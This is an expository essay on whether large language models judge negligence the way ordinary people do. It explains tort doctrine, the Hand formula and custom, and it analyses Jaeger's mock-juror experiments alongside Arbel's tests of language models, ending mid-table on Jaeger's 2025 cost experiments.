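# Do language models' moral judgments reflect human moral reasoning or recite legal and economic texts?

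## Negligence, the reasonable person and how language models are trained

Yonathan Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, gave accounts of accidents to several large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and had them judge whether somebody had been careless. Arbel's *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) reports that their ratings depended more on whether most people would have taken a precaution than on whether the precaution was worth its cost. Experiments in *The Empirical Reasonable Person* (2021), by the law professor and psychologist Christopher Brett Jaeger, had found the same priorities in people without legal training. Much legal and economic writing puts cost first, so Arbel takes the result as a sign that models have absorbed how ordinary people judge and do not merely recite the law books in their training data. Other explanations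 are possible, and telling them apart requires some knowledge of tort law and of how developers build the models.

Negligence is the branch of tort law (the law of civil wrongs) that deals with careless harm. Jaeger explains that American law by default leaves a loss with the person who suffers it. To shift the loss to a defendant, the injured person must prove that they were injured, that the defendant owed a duty of care, that the defendant breached it, and that the breach caused the injury. A defendant was careless, and so breached the duty, if they failed to act as a reasonable person would have in the circumstances. The reasonable person is an imagined careful person against whom the law measures real conduct.

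That measure takes little account of the defendant's abilities. In the English case of Vaughan v. Menlove (1837), Menlove built a haystack near the edge of his land and looked after it badly, despite repeated warnings that it was a fire hazard. It caught fire and burned down his neighbour's cottages. Menlove pleaded that he had done his best, but the court held him liable because a man of ordinary prudence would have done better. Courts adjust the standard for children, experts and people with physical disabilities, but generally not for poor judgment.

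Negligence law requires reasonable care but doesn't specify how much care is enough. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, give the example of a spill on a grocery store floor. The law sets no fixed time limit, such as three minutes, for cleaning it up. A reasonable time could mean the time most stores take, or the time a store ought to take regardless of what others do. Deciding how long a store ought to take is close to making a moral judgment, so a legal category like negligence can be used to test whether models judge as people do.

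### The Hand formula

The best-known attempt to say what reasonable care requires came from a case about a sunken barge. On January 4, 1944, the *Anna C*, loaded with flour, lay at a Manhattan pier with five other barges moored outside it. Two men working with a tug readjusted its lines badly, and all six barges broke adrift. A tanker's propeller made a hole near the bottom of the *Anna C*. The bargee, the man who looked after the barge, had gone ashore twenty-one hours earlier, so nobody saw that it was leaking. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, had to decide whether the barge's owner, who was claiming damages, had been careless too.

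Judge Learned Hand went through about a century of decisions on absent bargees, found no general rule in them, and explained why there could be none. The owner's duty varied with three things: the probability P that the barge would break away, the gravity L of the injury if she did, and the burden B of adequate precautions. Leaving out a precaution is negligent when

B < P × L.

Hand put no numbers into this. He remarked that the danger is greater in a storm or a crowded harbour, and that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". The court held only that, in a busy wartime harbour, the owner should have had somebody aboard during the working hours of daylight.

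Suppose a warehouse has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a fire that would do $2 million of damage to its neighbours. The expected loss PL is 0.001 × $2,000,000, or $2,000 a year. Under the rule, omitting a precaution that would eliminate the risk is negligent if the precaution costs $1,500 a year, but not if it costs $3,000. The $1,500 measure is a cost-justified precaution, one that costs less than the expected harm it prevents. A precaution that only halved the risk would reduce the expected loss by $1,000 a year, so the owner could omit it at $1,500 without being negligent. If a drought doubled the chance of fire, PL would rise to $4,000 and the rule would require even the $3,000 precaution.

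The formula became a prime example of law and economics, the school that explains and assesses legal rules by their efficiency. Weil criticises the formula in *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* but acknowledges that it is often seen this way. On a strict reading, the formula makes other people's habits irrelevant. Jaeger points out that a defendant who omits a cost-justified precaution is negligent even if nobody in society would have taken it. Likewise, conduct that passes the cost test is reasonable even if nobody believes it is.

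Legal scholars disagree about how far the formula is actually the law. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes systematic statements of American law known as restatements. Its third Restatement of Torts, in 2010, named likelihood of harm, severity of harm and burden of precautions as the "primary factors" in negligence. But according to *On Determining Negligence* (Gilles, 2001), standard jury instructions typically don't define the reasonable person, and *The Carroll Towing Company Case and the Teaching of Tort Law* (2001) reports that casebooks differ on how important the formula is.

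### Custom and *The T.J. Hooper*

An older idea ties reasonable conduct to what careful people commonly do. The words "ordinary prudence" in Menlove's case suggest this, and Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a justice of the Supreme Court, described the test of negligence as "a certain average of conduct".

If the reasonable person is literally the average person, the standard of care is rather low. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) notes that the average person may occasionally text while driving, but the reasonable person would not. Jaeger distinguishes an average version of the standard from an aspirational one, in which the reasonable person is more careful than most (he suggests around the ninetieth percentile). If a pedestrian slips on a banana peel that 25% of pedestrians would have noticed, she is negligent under the aspirational version but not under the average one, since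 most people would have slipped too. Both versions are based on observed behaviour, so unlike the Hand formula, neither can require a precaution that nobody takes.

Hand had dealt with the matter fifteen years before the barge case. In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale blew up, and two of the barges sank off the New Jersey coast. Four other tugs had put in at the Delaware Breakwater with their barges after receiving a weather report. The *Montrose* and the *Hooper* missed the broadcasts because their radio sets, which were the masters' private property, were out of order. Only one company on the coast supplied its tugs with sets. The court had to decide whether the owner of the two tugs could defend itself on the ground that hardly anybody in the business did so.

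Hand (1932), in *The T.J. Hooper*, held that following the custom of a trade does not settle whether someone took reasonable care. Reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, he wrote, "but strictly it is never its measure", because a whole trade may lag in adopting a new device. Courts must ultimately decide what care requires, and some precautions are so imperative that universal neglect does not excuse omitting them. The reasoning already resembles Hand's later formula, because a radio set cost little and protected against a great danger. The case did not require him to go this far, since he also observed that there was no settled custom on radio sets, which some tugs had and others did not.

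Lawyers take from the case the rule that custom is evidence of reasonable care but does not settle the question. Solomon (2014), in *Juries, Social Norms, and Civil Justice*, draws on the third Restatement to explain that the rule applies in both directions. Following a custom is evidence of care and departing from one is evidence of negligence, but neither binds the jury. In practice, Solomon reports, courts are more receptive to arguments from custom from plaintiffs than from defendants. Solomon thinks Hand was wrong and would give custom presumptive weight in both directions. On this view, it is unfair to call conduct wrongful when it matches prevailing norms, and it is up to legislatures and agencies to raise an industry's standards.

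Legal doctrine, meaning the rules found in cases, restatements, treatises and jury instructions, therefore allows for both the cost of a precaution and how common it is. This complicates any test of whether a model is reciting doctrine. A model that had learned only doctrine could still judge a defendant more harshly for skipping a precaution that nearly everyone takes. But if it applied the Restatement's word "primary" literally, it should respond to cost at least as strongly as to how common the precaution is.

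### How developers train a language model

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text from the tokens before it. Each error slightly changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions. The text includes judicial opinions and law review articles, as well as a great many arguments among ordinary people about who was in the wrong.

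The model cannot store all of its training text word for word. Arbel reports that Meta's Llama 3 has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, or about 214 tokens per parameter. To predict well, the model has to compress that text into general patterns, much as a person learns to recognise cats without remembering each one. It could still memorise particular passages, especially those that recur often, and the Hand formula is a short passage that lawyers have quoted for almost eighty years.

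A base model is a model that has had only pretraining, and it only continues text. Given the facts of an accident and a question about fault, it may answer the question or write a second exam question, since either could naturally come next in the document.

Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant with a certain character. Developers typically train the model on examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and the model is trained to produce more of the kind they prefer. Arbel notes that this step brings models closer to general human preferences. So when a chatbot agrees with ordinary people about carelessness, the agreement may come from its original training text or from the raters' preferences. Comparing a base model with the assistant built from it is one way to find out which.

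A persona prompt is an instruction to answer as a described person. One of Arbel's tells the model to answer as Mary Alvarez, a 61-year-old Hispanic woman with a high-school education who owns her home, leans Democrat and has an IQ of 102. The prompt changes only the text from which the model predicts and leaves its parameters unchanged. Arbel uses such prompts because models have learned both expert and lay ways of judging, and a persona may move them from one to the other. Without one, the model answers in default mode, in the voice of the helpful assistant.

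### Three strengths of the claim

To say that a model "reflects human moral reasoning" can mean at least three things, and they need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that the model gives the same verdicts as people. Patel and colleagues tested this by asking 26 models and 500 people about 25 quantities, such as the number of days one may take to accept a business contract, and comparing the spread of the answers. They told the models to give a number without any reasoning, and they say they are not interested in a specific reasoning process. A match on such questions is weak evidence of what drives the answers, because the questions do not vary one consideration while holding the others constant.

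A stronger claim is that the model's verdicts shift with the same factors as people's. Showing this requires pairs of cases that differ in only one respect. Suppose people rate a defendant's negligence at 8 out of 20 when few others would have taken the precaution, and at 13 when most would. A model that answers 12 and 17 is harsher than people in both cases, but its rating rises by the same 5 points. Arbel uses a weaker standard and calls a model "aligned" with human judgment if its ratings move in the same direction as people's, because a model's 6 out of 10 may not mean what a person's 6 means. This is sensible, but a model can then count as aligned even if it reacts twice or half as strongly as people.

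The strongest claim is that the model reaches its verdicts by a process similar to the human one. Arbel makes a claim of this kind when he writes that models have "internalized" the mental schemas behind lay judgment, but he measures only the direction in which judgments shift. Behaviour can establish that verdicts match and shift with the same factors, but it can only suggest a similar process, because quite different processes can produce the same answers. For example, two jurors and a model might all give a higher negligence rating when someone skips a precaution that 90% of people take. One juror may do so because ignoring a shared practice lets other people down. The other may infer that such a popular precaution must be cheap and useful, which is really a judgment about cost. The model may do so because restatements treat departure from custom as evidence of negligence.

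Arbel compares a student who has memorised the answer key with one who has learned the formulas. A new exam will usually expose the first student. But if two students have learned different formulas that have given the same answers so far, only questions on which the formulas disagree can tell them apart. Well-chosen cases can similarly rule out candidate processes behind a model's judgments, but they can't prove that the remaining one is the process humans use. The human process is also uncertain. Patel and colleagues describe the inputs to people's judgments of reasonableness, and their relative weights, as "largely unknowable". Researchers can at least inspect a model's parameters.

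## What people and models did when common practice and cost were varied

The human data come from four online experiments by Jaeger. In each, participants acted as jurors. They read vignettes, short written cases in which a defendant had failed to prevent an injury, and decided whether the defendant was negligent. Jaeger changed only one or two facts between versions of a case and assigned the versions at random, so a consistent difference in verdicts had to come from those facts.

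### Experiment One

Jaeger recruited 99 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They first read a standard Delaware jury instruction, which defines negligence as "the lack of ordinary care", and had to answer a question about it correctly to continue. Each then decided four lawsuits against companies. One plaintiff blamed a computer monitor's radiation for her skin cancer, and another blamed a baldness treatment for lasting damage to his skin and immune system. In a third case, with names taken from the haystack case of 1837, moist hay caught fire in a barn belonging to Menlove Farms, and the fire spread to Vincent Vaughan's land.

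In the fourth case, a trucking company called Dolman Transportation had to choose between new trucks for hauling chemicals, with tanks reinforced on every side, and older, cheaper ones reinforced only at the back. After reviewing the safety information and meeting consultants, the company bought the older trucks. Later, a tyre on Patrick Pendleton's car burst and the car swerved into the side of a Dolman tank, causing an explosion that burned him badly. Reinforced sides would have prevented the explosion.

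The vignette then gave the figures used in the Hand formula. Choosing the older trucks raised the risk of such an explosion by 1%, and an explosion would do $5,000,000 of damage, so PL was 0.01 × $5,000,000, or $50,000. The reinforced trucks cost $25,000 more than the older ones in one version and $75,000 more in the other. Under the formula, Dolman was negligent only in the first version, where the extra cost was less than PL. The vignette also gave the share of companies in Dolman's position that would have bought the reinforced trucks, which was either 10% or 90%.

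The two facts had two values each, making four combinations. Every participant saw each combination once, each time in a different lawsuit, with lawsuits randomly matched to combinations.

After giving a verdict, participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 10. Jaeger combined the two answers into one negligence rating from 0 to 21. A verdict of "not negligent" scored 10 minus the confidence, and a verdict of "negligent" scored 11 plus the confidence. A juror who cleared Dolman with a confidence of 7 scored 3, and one who found it negligent with the same confidence scored 18. Because a change of verdict moves the rating so far, a difference of a few points between two averages mostly reflects some jurors changing their verdicts and, to a lesser degree, all jurors becoming slightly more severe.

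The average rating was 15.25 when 90% of others would have taken the precaution and 10.27 when 10% would have, a commonness effect of 4.98 points. Participants gave a verdict of negligence in 77% of cases where the precaution was common and 49% where it was rare. Cost had a much smaller effect of 1.11 points, with ratings averaging 13.31 when the omitted precaution was cost-justified and 12.20 when it was not. If cost made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 13% of the time (p = .134), so the result is not statistically significant. The 95% interval, the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from −0.35 to 2.56. At the top of that range, cost would matter about half as much as commonness.

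Jaeger computed both effects for every participant and compared them directly, because two effects don't necessarily differ when one is significant and the other isn't. The commonness effect was larger by almost 4 points on average, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (t(98) = 3.619, p < .001).

Individual jurors' verdicts were less regular than the averages. Nineteen of the 99 jurors followed commonness exactly, finding negligence in both of the 90% cases and neither of the 10% cases. Five followed cost exactly, about as many as random answers would produce, since there were sixteen possible patterns of verdicts. The other 75 fitted neither pattern. And 42% of participants found the defendant negligent even when few others would have taken the precaution and it wasn't worth its cost. Information about other companies shifted people's judgments, but many other things also influenced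 them.

The same table of verdicts contains a hint that cost mattered when few others would have taken the precaution, but the pattern was not statistically significant and did not reappear when Jaeger repeated the study. When only 10% of others would have taken the precaution, 55 of the 99 participants found negligence if it was cost-justified and 42 if it was not. When 90% would have taken it, 76 found negligence in either case. If the pattern is real, perhaps people consider cost only when common practice gives them no reason to condemn.

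### A wider gap in cost, and other kinds of carelessness

Jaeger saw that Experiment One might have favoured commonness over cost, because the share of companies taking the precaution differed ninefold between versions while its cost differed only threefold. Experiment Two, with 111 new participants, kept the shares at 10% and 90% but set the precaution's cost at either one-ninth or nine times the expected saving (PL), an 81-fold difference. In the truck case, the expected saving was $100,000, and the safer trucks cost either $11,111 or $900,000 extra.

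Cost still had no visible effect. The average rating was 13.53 when the precaution was cost-justified and 13.70 when it was not, a small difference in the opposite direction from what cost-benefit reasoning predicts (p = .787). The 95% interval for the difference, calculated from the published statistics, is roughly −1.5 to 1.1 points. People were about as hard on a company that declined to spend $900,000 to save others $100,000 as on one that declined to spend $11,111 for the same saving. The effect of commonness was smaller than before, at 3.02 points, but still clearly significant.

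The last two experiments left cost out and tested how people use information about what others do. If people apply an average standard, negligence verdicts should jump once about half of others would have taken the precaution, whereas under an aspirational standard the jump should come much earlier, when only the most careful would have. In Experiment Three, 60 people judged five cases against companies, in which 0%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 90% of others took the precaution. The numbers finding negligence were 29, 34, 35, 44 and 49, respectively. The rise shows no obvious jump, and Jaeger describes it as mostly linear. Almost half of the participants found a company negligent for omitting a precaution that nobody in its position would have taken, which is the view Hand took in *The T.J. Hooper*.

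Experiment Four tested judgments of individuals instead of companies, and mostly of lapses instead of decisions. A driver failed to see an unconscious man on the road, a childcare worker did not hear a tornado siren, a doctor forgot to order antibiotics during an emergency, and another driver braked too late for a deer. The fifth case was a one-man version of the truck story. As the share of others who would have avoided the harm rose from 0% to 90%, the number of participants who found negligence was 15, 15, 20, 24 and then 39 out of 53. The verdicts of 18 people fitted an average standard and those of four fitted an aspirational one, compared with five and ten in Experiment Three. Jaeger suggests that people may expect more of a considered decision than of a snap reaction.

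Adding up the tables for all four experiments, participants found negligence in 77% of the 90% cases and 52% of the 10% cases. For cost, over the first two experiments, the figures are 67% and 64%. (Jaeger's summary gives slightly different percentages, based on totals that do not match the tables.)

The commonness result is solid for this kind of task. It appeared four times, in two different sets of cases, and was present in the first case each participant judged, before they could notice that the percentages varied. The cost result is less certain. Jaeger concedes that the jury instruction, which refers to "ordinary" care, may have led people to rely on custom, and that instructions written in economic terms might have a different effect. He also cites a 1967 experiment by Edward Green about a child who fell into an unattended swimming pool. Green varied such things as the height of the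 fence and the number of children living nearby, and found that several factors from the Hand formula did affect lay verdicts. People may therefore respond to risk and precaution when they can picture them, but make little use of dollar figures.

Dollar figures may even count against a defendant. Jaeger mentions studies by the economist W. Kip Viscusi in which mock jurors awarded punitive damages against companies for carrying out an explicit cost-benefit analysis. Cost was still unimportant in Jaeger's own data, but given these studies, that conclusion should be limited to cost as these vignettes present it.

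### Twelve models in August 2025

Arbel (2025), in *The Silicon Reasonable Person*, put Jaeger's four cases to twelve language models. The first version of the study came out in August 2025, and a revision in February 2026 used newer models and reached noticeably different results. (The article also contains studies of contracts and of consent.)

Arbel imitates a human experiment by treating each session with a language model as a new participant, since a model accessed through a developer interface keeps no memory between sessions. A model told in one session that 90% of companies would have bought the safer trucks has no access to another session where the figure was 10%, so it cannot adjust its answer to look consistent or to please an experimenter whose purpose it has guessed. Separate sessions may not, however, rule out recall of Jaeger's published results. Arbel used persona prompts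 to give the sessions some of the variety of a human sample, and deliberately departed from Jaeger's procedure in one way, by letting the models answer in free text, which a second language model turned into ratings.

In August, the twelve models, each with 117 personas judging four cases, gave 5,595 usable answers. Commonness shifted the ratings in the same direction as it had for people, but much less, and not significantly in every model. The shift was 5 points for people and at most 2.6 for any model. Cost had no significant effect, though most models tended to judge people slightly more harshly when the precautions they had skipped were cheap. On this evidence, the models resembled Jaeger's jurors but responded more weakly. Arbel concluded that cost played a minor role for both humans and models.

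Arbel also repeated the study without personas. Averaged over the models, the commonness effect was 0.6 without personas and 0.91 with them (apparently in points on the same scale), though the single closest model did better without one, at 4.6. Personas barely changed the cost effect. Arbel conjectured that the models had learned that social norms matter, and that playing an ordinary person led them to use that knowledge, but that they had no comparable understanding of economic factors to use.

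### Seven newer models in February 2026

Arbel's February 2026 revision no longer makes that conjecture. It used models from 2025, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Mistral Medium. The negligence results cover seven models and 99 personas, with 5,529 valid answers including those from runs in default mode.

Both effects were large in the newer models. When the models were given personas of ordinary people, the commonness effect was 9.71 points, almost twice the human figure, and the cost effect was 4.41 points, four times the human figure. In default mode, the commonness effect was 8.50 points and the cost effect was 6.75. Neither cost effect is plausibly due to chance. The newer models therefore respond to whether a precaution was worth its cost, and they respond to this more strongly without personas.

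Commonness still had a larger effect than cost on average, and in every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro. The headline claim that models, like people, put social norms above economic efficiency is based on this ordering. But the ordering doesn't show how close the two effects were, which can be measured simply as commonness's share of their sum.

| | Commonness effect | Cost effect | Commonness as a share of the two |
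|---|---|---|---|
| Jaeger's participants, Experiment One | 4.98 | 1.11 | 82% |
| Arbel's seven models, with personas | 9.71 | 4.41 | 69% |
| Arbel's seven models, default mode | 8.50 | 6.75 | 56% |

Common practice affected people's judgments more than four times as much as cost did. The ratio was about two to one for models with personas and about five to four in default mode, which is how a chatbot answers a user who simply asks whether somebody was careless. Arbel writes that social norms "dominate" in the models' judgments while economic considerations matter less. That describes the persona results fairly but somewhat overstates the default-mode results.

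A second problem with the headline is that the February models only partly reproduce the human result. Jaeger found that commonness affected people's judgments but cost made no detectable difference. The August models more or less matched this, with a commonness effect and a cost effect close to zero. The February models also showed a commonness effect, but their cost effect was not close to zero.

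Arbel's test of alignment does not settle this, because it measures whether a model's ratings move in the same direction as people's, and we don't know which way cost moves people's ratings. Cost moved them 1.1 points one way in Experiment One and 0.2 points the other way in Experiment Two.

The small size of the human study might explain the gap between people and models, and Arbel reasonably proposes rerunning it with more statistical power. With 99 participants, Experiment One had about a four-in-five chance of detecting a cost effect of around 2 points, and less chance of detecting a smaller one. If the true effect was 2.56, the top of the interval, and the commonness effect stayed at 4.98, the human share for commonness would fall from 82% to 66%, close to the 69% for models with personas. The default-mode share of 56% is harder to explain this way, because matching it would require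 a human cost effect of about 4 points, well outside the interval. I would read this differently if Experiment Two had found even a modest cost effect, but it found none despite giving cost every opportunity to matter.

The averages also hide differences between models. Mistral Medium came closest to people, with effects of 7.42 points for commonness and 1.69 for cost. Commonness therefore made up 81% of the combined effect, almost the same as the human share. Gemini 2.5 Pro was at the other end of the range, so the average effect of cost depends on which models are in the sample. The change between the two versions also suggests that the results depend on the choice of models. In August, Arbel took the agreement among twelve models as a sign that the pattern was general to language models. Six months later, with different models, the commonness effect had gone from weaker than the human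 one to twice as strong, and a cost effect had appeared where there had been none. The sample of personas also changed, so the models may not account for all of the difference.

Compared with default mode, personas moved the models' cost effect closer to the human one (from 5.64 points away to 3.30) and their commonness effect further from it (from 3.52 points away to about 4.7). Arbel says he cannot rule out that personas merely add random noise. Noise alone does not fit the results well, though, because it would tend to shrink both effects, and the commonness effect grew.

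### Why the two effects are hard to compare

All of these figures depend on the values Jaeger chose for commonness and cost. An effect measures how far ratings move between two chosen values, so it grows when the values are further apart. One factor can therefore seem to matter more than another because it was varied more widely. In Experiment One, commonness went from 10% to 90%, nearly the full possible range. Cost went from 0.5 to 1.5 times PL, a small part of the range that real precautions cover.

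If ratings rise linearly with commonness, as Experiments Three and Four roughly suggest, vignettes that used 40% and 60% would have produced a quarter of the commonness effect, because the gap would have been 20 percentage points instead of 80. The human commonness effect would have fallen from 4.98 to about 1.25 points, only slightly more than the cost effect of 1.11. For the models, the cost effect would have become the larger one, at 4.41 points against about 2.4 for commonness with personas, and 6.75 against about 2.1 in default mode. The same models' ratings would then have appeared to depend more on efficiency than on custom.

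Widening the gap in cost could have the same result, because in default mode the cost effect would have to grow by only about a quarter to overtake commonness. In Experiment Two, even an 81-fold difference in cost did not affect people's ratings. Arbel took the human benchmark from Experiment One and reports no comparable test of the models with the wider range. Such a test would be easy to run, and until someone runs it, the finding that commonness has a larger effect than cost in the models remains fragile.

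A judge who applied the Hand formula strictly would care only whether B was below or above PL, so the range of cost ratios would not matter, and 0.5 and 1.5 would work as well as one-ninth and nine. That judge's ratings would change sharply with cost but not with common practice. Neither people nor models behaved this way, which is good evidence that neither was mechanically applying the formula. The experiments are much weaker evidence about which consideration matters more to a judge who uses both, because common practice was measured as a percentage of companies and cost as a ratio of dollars, and the two have no common unit.

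The comparison between people and models is more reliable than the comparison between commonness and cost, because people and models saw the same pairs of values. The drop from 82% to 56% suggests that the February models leaned more towards cost than people did under the same conditions, although the three shares (82%, 69% and 56%) are not weights that anyone uses when making a judgment.

Subtracting the cost effect from the commonness effect gives a gap of 3.9 points for people and 5.3 for the models with personas (Arbel's comparison within matched units gives 4.81). By this measure, the ratings from models with personas look more weighted toward common practice than people's ratings do, but by share they look less so. The two measures disagree because the models' ratings moved more in response to everything. The share allows for that, so it is the better guide to relative emphasis.

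It is unclear why the models moved more. They may be more sensitive to the changes, or the larger shift could come from more uniform verdicts. When a fact changes, some human jurors switch verdicts and others don't, so the average moves only part of the distance between "negligent" and "not negligent". A model that gives much the same verdict in every session will tend to switch in most of them at once, so its average will move nearly the whole distance. Patel and colleagues found this kind of uniformity on a different task. When they asked how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a home, most of their models answered 24, while people's answers varied widely.

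The extremely small p-values in the February results, some with more than eighty zeros after the decimal point, show that these seven models respond reliably to these four stories, but not that other models would, or that the same models would with different stories. The thousands of answers all concern the same monitor, barn, truck and baldness cure, and in each story a company made a deliberate decision. Jaeger chose such cases partly because the Hand formula fits them best.

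### Later models

Nobody appears to have repeated Jaeger's design on models released since. The closest later test is the survey of reasonable quantities that Patel and colleagues published in September 2026. About half of its 500 human participants gave reasonable amounts, as the models did, and the rest gave ideal ones. Thirteen of the 25 questions came from the legal scholar Kevin Tobia, who had found in 2018 that people place a reasonable amount of something between the average amount and the ideal one. Tobia's result fits well with Jaeger's, since in both, common behaviour is only part of what people mean by reasonable.

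When asked what percentage of its profits a car manufacturer should reasonably spend on additional safety features, people gave a median answer of 15% and the models 5%. The models' answers also varied much less. The models could be readier than people to accept that safety can cost too much, as the February results suggest, or they could simply have a different idea of what car makers actually spend. The question mentions neither the harm the features would prevent nor what other manufacturers do, so the answers don't show which explanation is right.

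## The view that models have absorbed how ordinary people judge

Arbel explains these results by first observing that people judge reasonableness quickly, and can explain those judgments about as well as they can explain how to tie a shoelace or hit a baseball. He doesn't think this makes the judgments arbitrary, because they respond to many features of a situation at once, in patterns too complicated for anyone to write down as a rule. Language models are very good at finding complicated patterns in large amounts of data. They learned the patterns of poetry, computer code and street slang without a programmer spelling them out, so they may have learned the patterns in these judgments too.

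The next step in the argument is that a model can't memorise most of its training text, so it has to compress it by learning patterns that help predict what people write. Suppose somebody posts online that their neighbour never cleared the ice from his steps and a postman slipped and broke a wrist. To predict the replies, a model has to learn which details turn readers against the neighbour. If readers are harsher when everyone else on the street had cleared their steps, a model that has learned this will predict better. The legal definition of negligence helps much less, because hardly anyone replying will apply it.

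A model can learn how people judge from their verdicts even if they can't explain what influenced them, which is often the case. In Jaeger's *The Hand Formula's Unequal Inputs* (2025), mock jurors judged a negligence case against a cricket club, then rated how much the cost of the precaution, the probability of harm and the size of the loss had influenced them. They rated all three about equally, but only the probability had measurably changed their verdicts. A model that learned only from the reasons people give would misjudge how much each factor matters, but also learning from their verdicts could correct this.

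Arbel adds that models have a "majoritarian bent", because next-word prediction favours common patterns over rare ones and post-training pushes models further towards general preferences. He counts training on comment sections and social media, which critics often complain about, as an advantage here, because people argue there about who was careless. He suggests that a model may have better access to lay judgment than a Yale-educated judge, whose intuitions have been shaped by three years of law school and decades in the profession.

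This is a plausible account of how a model could learn lay judgment. Compression forces a model to generalise, but that alone doesn't favour lay judgment over legal doctrine. The Hand formula is also a very compact pattern, and a model needs something like it to predict the next sentence of a law review article. Arbel accepts that models have learned both expert and lay patterns, and that what they learn may be superficial or mistaken. The argument therefore makes it likely that a model can judge as lay people do, but doesn't establish which way of judging it will use when it reads about a lawsuit.

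To argue that models have absorbed how ordinary people judge, Arbel relies on cases where ordinary people and legal texts seem to disagree. He argues that a model that had merely memorised legal rules would show the opposite pattern to the human one. This argument works only if people really do judge as Jaeger's jurors did in 2021 and legal texts really do support the opposite judgment.

### Why people might judge by common practice

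Many people treat what most others do as a guide to what people should do. This is often sensible. If nine out of ten haulage companies buy the safer truck, they probably know something about trucks, and a juror who doesn't can defer to their judgment. People also come to rely on common precautions, so someone who skips one exposes them to a danger they had no reason to expect.

Jaeger's 2021 vignettes, however, already gave jurors the figures for working out whether the precaution was worth its cost, and their verdicts still depended heavily on what other companies did. The idea that jurors borrow other companies' judgment therefore doesn't fully explain the results. Jurors may have distrusted the figures or skipped the arithmetic, or common practice may be part of what they mean by "reasonable".

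Tobia defends a version of this second possibility in *How People Judge What Is Reasonable*. Most scholars define reasonable conduct either statistically, as what people do on average, or prescriptively, as what people should do, whether because it maximises welfare, respects rights or shows virtue. The statistical view would excuse any carelessness that is widespread enough, and it would make racist beliefs reasonable wherever most people held them. Tobia also quotes Justice Stephen Breyer of the US Supreme Court, who pointed out that judging a seventeen-year-old by the standard of a reasonable person doesn't mean pretending that he was the average American, "a working, married, 35-year-old white female with a high school degree".

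Tobia argues that reasonableness is a hybrid of the average and the ideal, much like the idea of what is normal. In three experiments, people's judgments of a reasonable quantity tended to fall between their judgments of the average and ideal quantities. For example, participants put the average period for returning a product at four weeks, the legally reasonable period at five and the ideal period at six. The same was true of quantities such as loan interest, construction delays and the number of loud events a football field in a residential area may hold each year. The average and the ideal together predicted the reasonable amount better than either did alone.

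The idea can be written as a weighted average,

R = wA + (1 − w)I,

where R is the reasonable amount, A the average, I the ideal and w a weight between 0 and 1. In the refund example w is one half, since ½ × 4 + ½ × 6 = 5. Now let the quantity be the amount of care a company takes. If more companies adopt a precaution, A rises and so does R, and a company that omits the precaution falls further short of what is reasonable. That gives a commonness effect. But if nobody takes the precaution and the ideal is to take it, R is still higher than A, so a company can be unreasonable while doing exactly what everyone else does. Almost half of Jaeger's participants in 2021 condemned a company in that position. Tobia's participants gave quantities and not verdicts of negligence, so applying the formula to negligence is an extrapolation, but it accounts for both findings.

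Tobia even counts Oliver Wendell Holmes among those who hold this view. Tobia reads Holmes's "average of conduct" as the average conduct of prudent people, which already includes an ideal, while scholars usually take it to mean the average of everybody.

Wu, Zhang and Gerstenberg provide more recent evidence in *How to make a reasonable person* (2026). They wrote eleven stories in which somebody causes harm, including one about a woman who shoots her abusive husband when he attacks her. They listed fifteen features of each defendant, covering demographic facts, habits and personality traits, and actions. One group of 150 participants rated how relevant, controllable or normal each feature was. Of another 200 who judged the cases, some picked the features that a reasonable person in the defendant's situation would share, and others picked those that a reasonable person would not have.

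The best predictor of whether people kept a feature was how normal it was. Each point of normality on a seven-point scale multiplied the odds of keeping a feature by about 3.7, compared with 1.3 for a point of relevance. So people seem to build the reasonable person by starting with the defendant and replacing abnormal features, especially those the defendant could have controlled. Of the few features they replaced, 95% were actions. When asked what they would change to prevent the harm, participants also tended to choose abnormal actions. If 90% of companies would have bought the safer trucks, then buying the dangerous ones is an abnormal action of this kind.

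Wu and colleagues measured normality but did not vary it experimentally, so their results show only an association. The word "normal" is also ambiguous. A participant who calls speeding abnormal may mean that few people do it or that nobody should. Tobia's account predicts this ambiguity, but the ambiguity makes it harder to tell how much of the effect comes from commonness alone.

None of this explains why people would neglect cost. A blend of average and ideal could include cost if people's idea of ideal care took account of it. People may leave it out because they dislike trading safety for money. This would fit Viscusi's finding that mock jurors punish companies for cost-benefit analysis, even when the company acted efficiently. To a juror who thinks nobody should put a price on a stranger's burns, a company that saved $75,000 by buying the weaker trucks is no better than one that saved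 $25,000. It may be worse, because it made more money from the danger. But Jaeger notes that Viscusi's studies were about punitive damages, the extra sums that courts award as punishment, and did not test judgments of negligence directly.

### Whether people really ignore cost

The most direct evidence comes from five experiments Jaeger published in 2025. In them, 1,046 people each judged a single case and rated from 1 to 8 how far they agreed that the defendant was negligent. Every case gave the cost of the precaution, the probability of harm and the size of the loss. Unlike the 2021 vignettes, the cases included nothing about what other people would have done.

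In the first case, a farmer, Dylan, chooses between two ways of working his land. The cheaper one carries some risk of a landslide that would destroy the barn of Pat, his neighbour downhill. Dylan chooses it, the landslide happens and Pat sues. The safer method would have cost $6 more in some versions and $100,000 more in others. Jaeger also varied the probability and the loss, but kept the lower extra cost below the expected loss and the higher one above it. In the second case, a man builds a cricket field beside a park without putting up a safety net, and in the third, a company does the same. The last two cases repeat the farmers' dispute with different figures.

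| Jaeger's 2025 experiments | Extra cost of the precaution | Average rating at low cost | Average rating at high cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One: farmer | $6 or $100,000 | 5.95 | 4.35 |
| Two: owner of a cricket field | $4 or $14,400 | 7.00 | 6.17 |
| Three: company with a cricket field | $4 or $14,400 | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| Four: farmer | $90 or $9,000 | 5.51 | 4.72 |
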